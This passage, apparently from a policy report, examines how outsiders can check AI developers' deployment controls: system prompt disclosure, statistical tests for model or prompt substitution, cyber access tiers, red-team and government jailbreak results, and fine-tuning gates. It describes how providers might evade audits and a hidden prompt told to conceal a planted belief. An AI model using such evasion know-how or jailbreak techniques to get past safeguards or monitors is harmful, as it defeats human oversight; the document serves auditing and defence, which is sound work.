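Text that a developer adds during a conversation is harder to verify. In the Opus 5 prompt, Anthropic tells Claude that it may send reminders when a classifier fires or some other condition is met, and names six of them, including one for cyber misuse and one for long conversations. This is evidence that classifiers monitor at least some chats. But Anthropic does not include the wording of the six reminders or the conditions that trigger most of them. Without the wording, readers cannot check Anthropic's statement that no reminder will ever loosen Claude's restrictions.

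Anthropic's published prompts also omit the tool descriptions, which list the tools a model has, such as web search or a program for running code, and explain how to use them. Willison considers these descriptions arguably more important than the published prompt for understanding what Claude can do in the app. They also matter for assessing controls, because any limit on a tool may be written there. Anthropic could add them to the same page without any new technique, since they are fixed text.

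Different products and groups of users may get different prompts. Anthropic at least acknowledges that it leaves some versions out. To close the gap, it would need to list every product and every version, give the share of conversations each is used in, and update the list when it tests new wording on a fraction of its users. Without that list, an outsider who confirms that one published prompt is accurate can't tell how many others are in use.

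Manual publication lags because somebody has to remember it, often during an emergency. Under Willison's alternative, the program that sends a new prompt to the company's servers would also send the file to the public repository, stamped with the time and the product. If xAI had done this in May 2025, the South Africa text would have become public as it went live, provided the employee used the normal route. The program would not publish text that an employee inserted by another route, and a company could switch publication off. In either case, outsiders would need evidence that doesn't come through the publisher, such as statistical tests of whether a given prompt is in use, or signed deployment logs.

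### Prompts that users obtain from models

When developers don't publish their system prompts, the prompts that users claim to have extracted from ChatGPT, Gemini and other chatbots are weak evidence of what the real ones contain. A model generates an account of its instructions in the same way as any other text, and it can paraphrase them, leave parts out or make them up. In April 2026 Willison listed 23 tools that Claude reported having. The list is probably close to right, but only Anthropic could confirm it.

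Extracted text may also be a real prompt that belongs to a different product, as the Grok 4 Heavy episode shows. Sometimes the text is authentic but isn't a prompt. In 2025 a user extracted a document of about 14,000 tokens (word fragments) from Claude Opus 4.5. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic confirmed the document was genuine, but the company had used it in training, so the model was reproducing it from its weights. Such text becomes good evidence once the developer confirms it, so outsiders still have to rely on the developer. Until then, it is best used as a reason to ask a specific question.

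### The case for keeping some text back

Developers can reasonably argue that publishing the details of a safeguard helps people get around it. Anthropic acted on this argument in June 2026, though the case concerned safeguards in general and not prompt text. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* reports that Anthropic had restricted the use of Fable 5 for building rival frontier models and at first hid the restriction from users to make it harder to evade. After an outcry, it disclosed the restriction but kept it in place. The episode suggests that users have a strong claim to know that a restriction exists, because it may explain why the product fails them, but a much weaker claim to know the exact wording or threshold that triggers it.

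By that test, Anthropic's naming its reminders without printing them is defensible for the one on cyber misuse, but harder to defend for the long-conversation reminder, whose stated purpose is to help Claude keep to its instructions.

Companies also worry about trade secrets. Anthropic and OpenAI have cited them when seeking control over what outside evaluators publish (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*), and they could make the same argument about a prompt that took months to refine. The argument seems weak for general behaviour rules, since Anthropic has published its own where competitors can read them for two years and remains among the leading developers. It is stronger for prompts written by business customers, which may contain prices, internal procedures or supplier names, and which are not the developer's to publish.

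The Future of Life Institute, however, argues that undisclosed prompts make it difficult for outside experts to verify safety claims or repeat a developer's results. The AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* calls on companies to release both their prompts and their specifications, the documents that set out the values they try to train into a model, because a company could get around a rule that covered prompts alone. It suggests that governments consider making both compulsory. If OpenAI tried to slip something sinister into its specification, the paper says, "we would know". That is true of the published document, but as the missing Grok sentence showed, a company can also give its model text that it never published.

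Most of the disagreement is about making system prompts public, but developers can also disclose them to a limited audience. Signatories to the EU code of practice give their system prompts to the AI Office. The Future of Life Institute lists OpenAI and Google DeepMind as signatories, though neither publishes its prompts. A developer could show sensitive passages to an auditor and publish only the purpose, length and date of each one. It could add a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text, so the auditor could later detect any changes.

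## Statistical tests of the model and prompt behind an interface

Outsiders can test whether a service uses its published system prompt by giving that prompt to the same model and comparing its replies with the service's. If the service does use the prompt, the replies should be similar. Chatbots rarely answer a question the same way twice, because the software picks each token partly at random, so a difference between two individual answers doesn't show that the prompts differ. The tester has to compare a collection of answers from each source.

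The tester starts from the null hypothesis that both collections come from the same source, then calculates how often chance alone would make them differ as much as they do. The test can report a difference when the source is the same, and the tester sets the rate of these false alarms, usually at 5%. It can also miss a real difference. Its power is the share of real differences it detects, which depends on how large the difference is and how many replies the tester collects.

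### Prompt Detective

Levin, Cherepanova and colleagues designed Prompt Detective in 2025 to help companies find out whether somebody else was using their system prompt without permission. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, set out its steps:

1. The tester writes a set of task prompts, which are questions likely to draw different answers under different instructions.
2. The tester sends each question several times to the service, and equally often to a reference copy of the model that runs under a known system prompt. Twenty questions asked ten times each would give 200 replies from either side.
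3. An embedding model turns every reply into a long list of numbers, such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
4. The tester averages the lists on each side and computes the cosine similarity of the two averages. It equals 1 when they point in exactly the same direction and falls as they diverge.
5. For each question, the tester pools the replies from both sides, shuffles them, deals them into two new groups of the original size, and computes the similarity again. The tester repeats this many times.
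6. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the similarity is as low as the real one, or lower.

Shuffling works because the labels "service" and "reference" are arbitrary if both sides run under the same prompt, so reassigning them should make little difference to how far apart the two groups are. The tester shuffles within each question so that both groups always contain the same mix of subjects.

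Suppose the real similarity is 0.962, and 4 of 1,000 shuffles give 0.962 or less. Then p = (4 + 1)/(1,000 + 1), or about 0.005. The added ones count the real arrangement among the possible ones, so p can never be zero. (Kröger and Barkett's version leaves them out and would give 0.004.) Both figures are below 0.05, so the tester concludes that the prompts differ. A p of 0.005 means that identical prompts would produce a similarity this low about once in 200 tests, not that there is a 0.5% chance that the prompts are the same. If 300 shuffles had come out that low, p would be about 0.30, and the evidence would be insufficient to conclude that the prompts differ.

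How strongly a system prompt shows in a model's replies depends heavily on the questions asked. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, collected 288,000 replies from four model families and found that the choice of prompt explained 24.4% of the variation between replies on average. The figure was 42.9% for school mathematics problems, since prompts affect how a model lays out its working, but 1.7% for MMLU, a set of exam questions with fixed answers. Their own method, which is closely related to Prompt Detective, needed only 25 questions to work reliably, but it was easily disrupted when answers were short. Adding one sentence that asked for a formal tone cut its score on one such task from 0.978 to 0.547, where 0.5 is chance.

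An outsider could try Prompt Detective on Claude, because Anthropic publishes a prompt for its app and sells the same models through an API. The tester would supply the published prompt through the API and compare the replies with the app's. But the test would probably report a difference even if the published prompt were accurate, because the app also gives the model tool descriptions and other text that Anthropic doesn't publish.

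### Detecting political steering

Kröger and Barkett adapted Prompt Detective to compare a service's replies with its own earlier replies, because they worried that a company might quietly tilt a chatbot towards an ideology. The tester stores a batch of replies on a sensitive topic and later checks whether new replies to the same questions still resemble them.

They simulated the steering by editing system prompts. In one experiment, the edits gave the model a religious outlook. In the other, harder experiment, the edits made it believe in a conspiracy theory and told it not to mention the belief, and the test questions covered politics in general. GPT-4o wrote the questions, with instructions to produce five per experiment. Across GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4, the test detected 407 of 417 edited prompts and raised 5 false alarms in 183 comparisons where nothing had changed.

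Kröger and Barkett then added a conservative Christian worldview to the long prompt that xAI had published for Grok 4. The test detected the edit in all 37 trials and raised no false alarm in 13 controls. All 37 trials used the same edited prompt, which makes this weaker evidence than it looks. They also wanted to test the text behind the Grok incident of May 2025, but nobody had made it public.

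An alarm from this test shows that the replies changed, but not that they became biased. Even typing errors in a system prompt can trigger one. The test is most useful for deciding when to check the replies for bias. Someone still has to do that by reading them or, as the paper suggests, scoring them against the positions of political parties.

### Model equality testing

The same reasoning applies to the model itself. Many customers reach an open-weight model such as Meta's Llama through a hosting company, which can save money by quantising the model (storing its weights with fewer digits). *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a formal test for such changes. The null hypothesis is that, for the tested prompts, the service and a reference copy produce every possible reply with the same probability. The researchers ran the reference copy themselves, using Meta's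 published weights.

The test measured the difference between reference replies and service replies with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy. This statistic adds the average similarity between two reference replies to the average similarity between two service replies, then subtracts twice the average similarity between a reference reply and a service reply. Similarity is the number of positions at which two replies have the same token. If pairs from the same side match at 12 positions on average and mixed pairs match at 9, the discrepancy is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6 before scaling. If both sides ran the same model, all three averages would be about equal and the discrepancy would be close to zero.

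The test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked models when it used 25 passages to continue and an average of 10 replies to each. A watermark is a statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made. The test detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps, even when the training data was computer code and the test passages came from Wikipedia. It nearly always detected a completely different model, although its power fell to about 75% for some pairs of Llama models.

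Gao and colleagues then tested 31 live Llama services from nine companies in the summer of 2024 and flagged 11. Each audit cost less than $1. Every Perplexity service failed every test, while all of Together AI's services passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI. Nothing suggests that this affected the outcome, and others can check the work because the team released its code and data.

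Later work was less encouraging. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports power below 20% for detecting quantised versions of smaller models. It also found large discrepancies between copies of the same model, even at a reputable host, because the software used to run a model can change its output.

### The rank-based uniformity test

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test designed to be hard for a dishonest provider to recognise. Because asking a service the same question ten times is conspicuous, the test sends 100 different questions taken from real conversations, each only once. It then compares the service with a local copy of the model, which generates 100 replies to each question.

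The local copy also supplies a score for how unusual the wording of each reply is. At every position, the model ranks all the tokens it might have produced next. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens that actually appear, so a reply full of unlikely words scores high. The tester then finds where the service's reply falls among the 100 local ones:

r = (number of local replies with a lower score + a random share of any ties) / 100

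If the service runs the same model, its reply is equally likely to land anywhere in the order, and over 100 questions the values of r should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If most of them are above 0.8, the service is producing words that the reference model seldom would. The Cramér–von Mises test measures how far the values are from an even spread. With the n values sorted from smallest to largest, it computes

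ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

where r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest value. The tester rejects the null hypothesis if an ω² this large would arise less than 5% of the time by chance.

Zhu and colleagues assumed that the provider might send only some requests to the altered model, so they averaged statistical power over every possible share, from none to all. Their figures are therefore not directly comparable with those of Gao and colleagues, who assumed that every reply came from the altered model.

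| Change | Equality test, as Gao and colleagues reported it (about 250 replies) | Equality test in Zhu and colleagues' trial (100 replies, averaged power) | Rank-based test in the same trial (100 replies, averaged power) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation to 4 bits | 77% median, over several kinds of quantisation and a watermark | 0.21 to 0.63 | 0.39 to 0.64 |
| Quantisation to 8 bits | Included in the figure above | 0.04 to 0.16 | 0.05 to 0.13 |
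| Fine-tuning | Above 50% after one pass through the data | Lower than the rank-based test | Detects changes within the first pass |
| Hidden prompt that disables safety rules | Not tried | 0.75 to 0.82 | 0.86 to 0.90 |
| Different model | 100%, except within the Llama family | Lower than the rank-based test | Highest of the methods tried |

The hidden prompt row is the most relevant to deployment controls. Zhu and colleagues added known jailbreak prompts, which tell a model to ignore its safety rules, and both tests detected them easily. These prompts probably affect nearly every reply, so a subtler instruction would be harder to detect. Both tests almost entirely missed mild quantisation.

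### Telling a new model from a new prompt

Several research groups published new tests in 2026, mostly because honest providers kept failing the older ones. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept the weights of five models fixed and changed only the system message. When the message was a single space, the equality test reported a different model for three of the five models. Over 15 comparisons with three different messages, the equality test was wrong 10 times and the rank-based test 8 times.

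These results are false alarms if the test is meant to identify the model, but correct detections if it is meant to reveal a change in the prompt. The tester cannot tell from the result whether the model or the prompt has changed.

Wang and colleagues' test records which tool a model picks when several would work equally well, such as three calendar programs for arranging a meeting, and ignores the wording of replies. A model acquires these tool preferences in training, and a system prompt rarely changes them. With 20 such situations repeated 50 times each, the test distinguished all 630 pairs of different models and gave 1 false alarm in the 15 comparisons. A tester could also run a test of wording. If the wording has changed but the tool choices haven't, a new prompt or new settings are a more likely explanation than a new model.

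They also used a much simpler clue, the number of input tokens that an API usually reports. If that number is consistently higher than the tester's own count, somebody has probably added text. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many hosting companies, the counts for 44% of 75 services did not match the model's official template. The excess gives the approximate length of a hidden prompt but not its content, and the test relies on the provider reporting the number honestly.

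A tester can also calibrate a test to tolerate ordinary differences between honest providers, but this makes it less able to detect substitution. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) allowed for variations in randomness settings, repetition penalties and default system prompts. Calibrated this way and given 200 requests, the equality test and the rank-based test never detected a provider that sent 10% of requests to a cheaper model. The team's own method first adjusts for any shift that affects all replies together, then counts the individual replies that remain extremely improbable for the claimed model. It kept false alarms below 7% on 26 services that the team classed as honest, and detected substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one of the other settings, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, it almost never detected the change.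 The team works for a company, TokenRhythm Technologies, and adapted the rival methods itself, so an independent comparison would be useful.

### Closed models and the missing reference copy

The political-steering test compares a service with its own past behavior, but the other tests described so far need a copy of the model that the tester can trust. Anyone can download Llama, but outsiders cannot download OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude.

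The developer's official API can stand in for that copy when the suspect is a reseller. *KBF* (2026) describes a test of this kind that caught all 155 substitutions tried and raised no false alarms in 16 controls. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) proposes a way to estimate the fraction of requests a reseller diverts to a cheaper model. Wang and colleagues compared nine OpenAI models on OpenRouter with the official versions, and all nine matched. But they also cite an earlier survey in which 45.8% of the reseller services tested failed an identity check, including one that sold GLM-4-9B, a small open model, as GPT-5.

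These tests don't help when the developer itself is being examined. If OpenAI changed the model behind its own API, the reference would change too. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot be used on a fully closed model without a trusted reference. An outsider can still compare two of the developer's products, or compare one product's current outputs with its earlier ones.

### Drift detection

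Comparing an interface's current outputs with its earlier ones requires no trusted copy of the model, because the null hypothesis is only that nothing has changed since the first sample. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why this comparison is useful with a 2025 case in which faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's replies and went undetected for weeks. At the worst point, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

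The method uses the few prompts for which the model's two most probable first tokens are almost exactly tied. When a user sets the randomness to zero, the software always takes the most probable next token, so most prompts give the same first token every time, even after a slight change to the model. With a tied prompt, either token may appear, but a slight change to the model breaks the tie and one of them stops appearing. Mathematically, as the randomness falls towards zero, the signal of a small change disappears for an ordinary prompt and grows without limit for a tied one.

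The tester finds tied prompts by sending random inputs three times each and keeping those that produce more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the commercial services. After that, the tester needs only a few one-token replies to check whether the ties still hold, which costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods that also rely on replies alone. Chauvin and colleagues tried it on 131 services from 34 providers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method that can detect a single step of fine-tuning, but it works only on services that disclose token probabilities, and most do not.

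Tests this sensitive also detect harmless changes, such as a move to different chips, an update to the software that runs the model or a corrected spelling mistake in the prompt. In one case, the equality test reported a difference in 100% of trials. Zhu and colleagues traced the result to a missing space at the start of each reply, and the share fell to 21% once they restored it. A dated change log helps testers interpret such alarms. If an alarm coincides with a published change to the prompt, it has an obvious explanation. Otherwise, the tester has a specific question to ask the developer.

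### Eighteen false alarms a year

Someone who tests a service every day at the 5% significance level should expect about 18 false alarms a year (365 × 0.05) by chance, even if the developer changes nothing. If the daily tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in the first 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%.

The standard remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. For daily tests over a year, a threshold of 0.05/365, about 0.00014, keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%. Prompt Detective could never raise an alarm at that threshold with 1,000 shuffles, because its smallest possible p-value would be 1/1,001, or about 0.001. The tester would need at least 7,299 shuffles, which take only computing time. Keeping the same power would also require more replies each day, which cost money.

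A cheaper remedy is to repeat the test whenever it raises an alarm and count the alarm only if the second test raises one too. This would leave about 0.9 false alarms a year (365 × 0.05 × 0.05) if the two tests are independent. They aren't independent if both use the same stored baseline, because an unrepresentative baseline will make every later day look different. The tester should store several separate baselines at the start, since it's impossible to sample a past month's service later.

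### When a test finds nothing

A tester who finds no difference has learned little without knowing the test's power. In one setting that Mei and colleagues tried, their method had a power of 33% against a provider that replaced a tenth of its replies, so it would have missed the substitution about two times out of three.

Rare triggers are a more serious problem when checking a system prompt. Suppose a hidden instruction affects one conversation in 1,000. A tester who sends 200 ordinary questions has about an 18% chance of touching the subject at least once, and one odd reply among 200 would not be enough to flag a problem. A tester who suspects a particular subject should ask about it directly. Without a suspected subject, ordinary questions may still reveal the instruction, since in the conspiracy experiment, beliefs the model was told to hide still showed in its answers on general politics.

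Providers might also recognise a test and behave well while it runs. In *AgentProv*, Wang and colleagues trained a small model to imitate a larger one's tool choices in 48 test situations. The imitation passed on those 48 but failed on 12 new ones, so testers have good reason to keep some questions private and replace them often. A reseller may also answer only the questions it recognises with the genuine model, so *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) weighs the evidence from each question separately before combining it. Providers can sometimes avoid detection by substituting a different model for only some requests. In another of Wang and colleagues' trials, a provider that substituted GPT-4o mini for GPT-4o escaped detection once it answered half the requests with GPT-4o.

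### Controls that leave no trace in replies

These tests can check two of the five parts of a claim about a control: whether a service matches its description, as long as the description names a model or gives the text of a prompt, and whether the service stays the same over time. The results apply only to the product, the account and the days that the tester sampled.

Statistical tests of a model's replies cannot detect monitoring by a classifier that flags messages without blocking them, because the replies stay the same. The null hypothesis is true whether or not the classifier is running, so asking more questions would not help. The tests also miss account checks, such as proof of identity for an access tier or a fine-tuning gate, because these take place before the model writes anything. An outsider has to test those by applying for access and seeing who gets in.

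## Outside tests and incidents involving access tiers and fine-tuning

An outsider testing an access tier first has to know who should be admitted and what access they should receive. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish this information for cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers need many of the same skills.

### OpenAI's tiers for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra first to a limited group of vetted organisations in Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. Ordinary customers can now use Astra too, with standard safeguards, and joining Daybreak affects how much security work the model will do for them.

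OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two access tiers. Daybreak Blue is for most defenders, and Daybreak Red is for teams that research vulnerabilities or stage authorised attacks. OpenAI wrote that it controls access through identity verification, account security, monitoring, restrictions on use and legal attestations. Access to GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that OpenAI launched in November, requires separate approval in addition to Red access.

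OpenAI changed the rules for GPT-6 Astra within days. On 21 November its help page said that Blue users got the model with standard safeguards and that only Red customers got reduced refusals. By 30 November OpenAI was also offering reduced refusals on GPT-6 Astra to Blue users in organisations approved for Red, though the newer GPT-6.2 Astra still required Red. Finding a Blue user with reduced refusals on GPT-6 Astra would therefore have been evidence of a fault on 21 November, but could have been consistent with the rules on 30 November. Testers should save a dated copy of the rules with their results.

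Approval takes effect only after an administrator enables Daybreak and, in most cases, the user switches it on for the request. A tester who overlooks the switch will record standard refusals and may wrongly conclude that the tier gives its members no benefit.

### One Anthropic model under two names

Anthropic sells one set of model weights as two products. Its *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1, which is open to everyone, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in the same way in June.

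For Fable 5.1, Anthropic screens all traffic with a probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity. The probe passes anything related to cyberattacks to a classifier, which helps decide whether to block it. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, then answers the blocked request. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives users no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does, because the classifiers fired consistently in all its cyber tests. For this reason, it published no cyber scores for Fable 5.1. Anthropic's conclusion is unusually testable, since an outsider could compare the two models' scores on a public benchmark.

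Customers who want the looser safeguards for security work apply to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which has had three tiers since October 2026. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware, Red Team Access covers authorised attacks, and Specialized Access covers authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government.

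| | OpenAI's Daybreak | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Blue: adults and organisations. Red: organisations, with some individuals as exceptions | Defense: individuals and organisations. Red Team and Specialized: organisations only |
| Identity checks on individuals | Identity verification and a physical security key | Government photo ID and possibly a live selfie |
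| Checks on organisations | May ask about security work, intended use and "verification or trust information" | Legal name, address and registration number, with proof of security work for the higher tiers |
| Limit on users | None stated | None by default for Defense, 75 for Red Team, 25 for Specialized |
| Revocation | No terms for misuse. Individuals without a security key by 1 October 2026 were to lose access | May "review, narrow, or withdraw" access at its sole discretion if it sees policy violations |

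Anthropic's terms on revoking access are clearer than OpenAI's, but they only allow Anthropic to withdraw access. They do not commit it to doing so within a certain time or after a certain kind of violation, so an outsider could not show that Anthropic had broken them. OpenAI may have similar powers under its general terms. To judge whether either company uses its powers, an outsider would need to know how many times it has approved and withdrawn access, with reasons and dates.

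Software enforces some of Anthropic's conditions. If an organisation exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 users in the developer console, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. Other conditions depend on customers' own statements. Applicants for Red Team Access attest that they run background checks on staff and control the devices they use, and in-house teams confirm that somebody with authority over the target approves each test in advance. The model is unlikely to detect a false claim, since Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5.

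The controls also vary by platform. According to an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page, Amazon's cloud service Bedrock did not yet support human review of automated safety flags, which the programme requires by default. Anthropic therefore limited the programme on Bedrock to organisations that already had an exemption from its data retention rules. Those organisations could use it with no data retained, although Anthropic says it requires retention to monitor for misuse. Anthropic may have good reasons to trust these customers, but its own page shows that it does not retain data on everyone in the programme.

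### Testing with an ordinary account

In the simplest outside test, the tester uses an account with no special approval to send requests that the published rules reserve for a restricted tier. The tester records the answers, along with the product, model, settings and date. An outsider can also apply for a tier without meeting its conditions and see whether the developer refuses. Applying under a false identity would break the developer's rules and possibly the law, so testers need either applicants who describe themselves truthfully or the developer's permission.

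An outside tester cannot tell from a refusal alone which control produced it. OpenAI measured how often its models complete requests for advanced attack work, such as bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with every safeguard on and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, which removes the filters around the model. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol that OpenAI trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. Nearly all of Sol's refusals of these requests came from its training, so an outsider who tested Sol with them would see almost the same results whether the filters were on or off.

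With Fable 5.1, a tester can make the opposite mistake and report a failure when the safeguard has worked, because the user may still get a fluent answer written by Opus 4.8. Before calling the answer a failure, the tester has to find out which model replied, either from a notice in the product or with the statistical tests described earlier.

Testers and developers can also disagree about what counts as a failure. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs, a testing company, which spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1's safeguards and reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that the model had done permitted repair work in one and that the other ten consisted of requests its policy allows. Four of those ten sessions ended in a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a security flaw, though Trajectory Labs never obtained one from Fable 5.1 alone. Anthropic's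 reading is fair if the claim is that the classifiers block what the policy forbids, but the four sessions are some evidence against the broader claim that Fable 5.1 gives attackers no useful help. Anthropic says it would expect weaker models to get similar results unaided.

### How much a clean result proves

If a developer claims that nobody outside an access tier can ever get the help reserved for it, one confirmed failure refutes the claim. A test that finds no failures can't prove the claim, but it does limit how common failures are likely to be.

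If a share p of requests gets through, the chance that n random and independent requests all fail to get through is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who sends 300 requests and sees no failures can find the highest plausible p by setting this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

Because none of the 300 requests got through, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. At just under that rate, a service that received a million such requests would still answer nearly 10,000 of them. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 requests without a failure. A single failure among the 300 would have refuted the claim of full coverage and raised the upper limit on the rate to about 1.6%.

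Some faults affect particular accounts rather than particular requests. For example, a software error might put one account in every 1,000 into the wrong tier. A tester with 300 randomly chosen accounts would have about a 26% chance (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰) of including at least one faulty account. If the tester instead sent 300 requests from a single randomly chosen account, the chance that the account was faulty would be only 0.1%.

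An outsider would need about 3,000 accounts to have a 95% chance of including a faulty one. That might be possible with free accounts if the developer did not ban them first, but it is hardly possible in a tier that requires government photo ID from every individual applicant. The identity checks that make the tier credible also prevent outsiders from sampling it, so anyone who wants to know how many members were wrongly approved needs the developer's records.

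Testers also have to divide their requests among many versions of the service. OpenAI's help page of 21 November lists ten models or groups of models at three levels of access, which makes 30 combinations. If a tester with access to all of them divided 300 requests equally, each combination would get ten. Ten requests without a failure would show only that the combination's failure rate is below about 26%. To show that the rate is below 1% for every combination, the tester would need almost 9,000 requests without a failure.

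All of these figures assume random requests, but attackers look for weak points and return to any they find. A control that fails on 0.5% of ordinary harmful requests might fail every time for someone who has discovered the right wording. Expert testers imitate such attackers, so their results are more informative about determined misuse, but the formula does not apply to those results. 10a Labs, another company Anthropic hired, sent more than 6,700 prompts to Fable 5.1 and got nothing that could serve as a weapon. Those prompts were not a random sample, so the failure rate of below 0.05% that the formula would give for 6,700 prompts would be meaningless.

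Gray Swan, a security company, reported a result that is easier to interpret because it shows what was attempted and what share succeeded. Its automated attacker tried to get useful information on 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use questions (those with both legitimate and harmful uses). It succeeded on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones, though another attacker might do better. Anthropic published all three companies' results in its own report, so readers also depend on Anthropic's choice of testers and its account of what they found.

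### Government tests and the GPT-5.5 case

Government institutes have more expertise than most outside testers, and developers often give them access before release. Testing this early makes it harder to verify deployment controls, because the public may get a different version from the one an institute tested.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes an early collaboration in which the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and later attacked the released product. CAISI found two new vulnerabilities and combined them with an attack on the AI agent itself to achieve a complete break-in about half the time. The test concerned the product's security rather than an access tier, but it provided direct evidence about the service people were using.

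In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the safeguards on GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released to the general public while relying on those safeguards to restrict dangerous cyber help to vetted users. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. OpenAI said that it had addressed the problem and that its own campaigns with outside testers had confirmed that the launch version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. But AISI could not run the tests it needed "to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration".

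The public therefore had independent evidence that an earlier configuration failed, but only OpenAI's account of its replacement. The new safeguards may have been excellent, and OpenAI also monitored users and could ban them, as Transformer acknowledges. Still, the earlier failure made independent confirmation more important, and the team that had broken the earlier version in six hours was well placed to test whether the new one was better.

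Transformer concludes that neither OpenAI nor any other developer should be the one to decide whether a model is safe to release. The case doesn't support a claim that broad, because someone could accept OpenAI's right to decide and still want AISI to finish its tests. It does support the narrower conclusion that a safeguard test's results apply only to the version tested. OpenAI could have given AISI the exact launch configuration and enough time to repeat its attack before release. Failing that, AISI could have repeated the attack on the public service afterwards. If the attack had failed, that would have shown that OpenAI had stopped that jailbreak, but not that AISI couldn't find another.

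Press coverage can obscure which version of a model a result applies to. In December 2026 AISI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* explains, well below its headline, that the models AISI tested lacked the public versions' guardrails against cyberattacks. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the company had added stricter safeguards and further checks on users at launch, according to РБК-Украина's *GPT-6 Astra прошла самый сложный кибертест британского правительства*. AISI's result is a reason to want those safeguards, but it doesn't show whether they work.

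Similar gaps were common a year earlier. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers gave their outside testers. Google DeepMind's testers used a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro with the safety filters off. Anthropic gave AISI an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI provided early versions and final launch candidates of GPT-5, including a version with the normal filters on. xAI said it released the same version of Grok 4 that had gone through the final round of safety tests, but the filters and system prompt around the model could still have differed from those tested.

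Even a developer's own figures may describe a configuration that nobody uses. In one set of tests, Anthropic sent Fable 5.1 clearly harmful requests in seven languages. The model gave harmless responses to 94.67% of them through the API without a system prompt, and to 99.53% with a near-final version of the Claude app's prompt. The failure rate was about 11 times as high without the prompt (5.33% against 0.47%). Neither figure includes the classifiers that Anthropic adds in production, so the public service may do better than both. Anthropic states these conditions clearly, but neither figure is the failure rate of Fable 5.1 in use.

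### Fine-tuning gates

Training can remove the refusals that an access tier is supposed to keep in place. OpenAI did this deliberately when it took a model that completed almost no advanced attack requests and trained it into GPT-5.6-Cyber, which completes 95.0% of them. Customers have less control over training than OpenAI does, so their fine-tuning might remove fewer refusals. But a customer who got harmful training data past the fine-tuning gate could still end up with a less restricted model without applying for a tier. A claim that only vetted users can get such a model therefore depends on the fine-tuning gate as well as the identity checks.

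The developer's filters can still protect the fine-tuned model, because it normally runs on systems the developer controls, but they may need fresh testing. A probe like the one Anthropic uses for Fable 5.1 reads the model's internal activity, which fine-tuning changes, so a probe that worked well on the original model might miss more on the fine-tuned one.

OpenAI and Anthropic write much less about these gates than about their tiers, at least in the documents that describe the tiers. OpenAI's two Daybreak pages do not mention customers' fine-tuning, the table of contents in Anthropic's system card has no heading for it, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index does not score it. An outsider can still work out what a complete gate would have to check and what records each check should leave.

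| Stage | What the developer can check | Records an outsider would need |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The customer's identity and purpose, and the contents of the training file | The approval decision, a hash of the file, the scanner's version and threshold, and any decision to overrule it |
| During training | Whether the job uses the approved file and settings, and whether early versions of the model behave badly | The training log, a hash of the file actually used, and any changes or halts |
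| After training | Whether the retrained model answers harmful requests that the original refused | The test questions, both models' results, the release decision, and the time of the customer's first request |

Researchers have repeatedly found that this kind of screening is incomplete. A clean scan of the training file is therefore weak evidence on its own, and tests of the finished model matter more.

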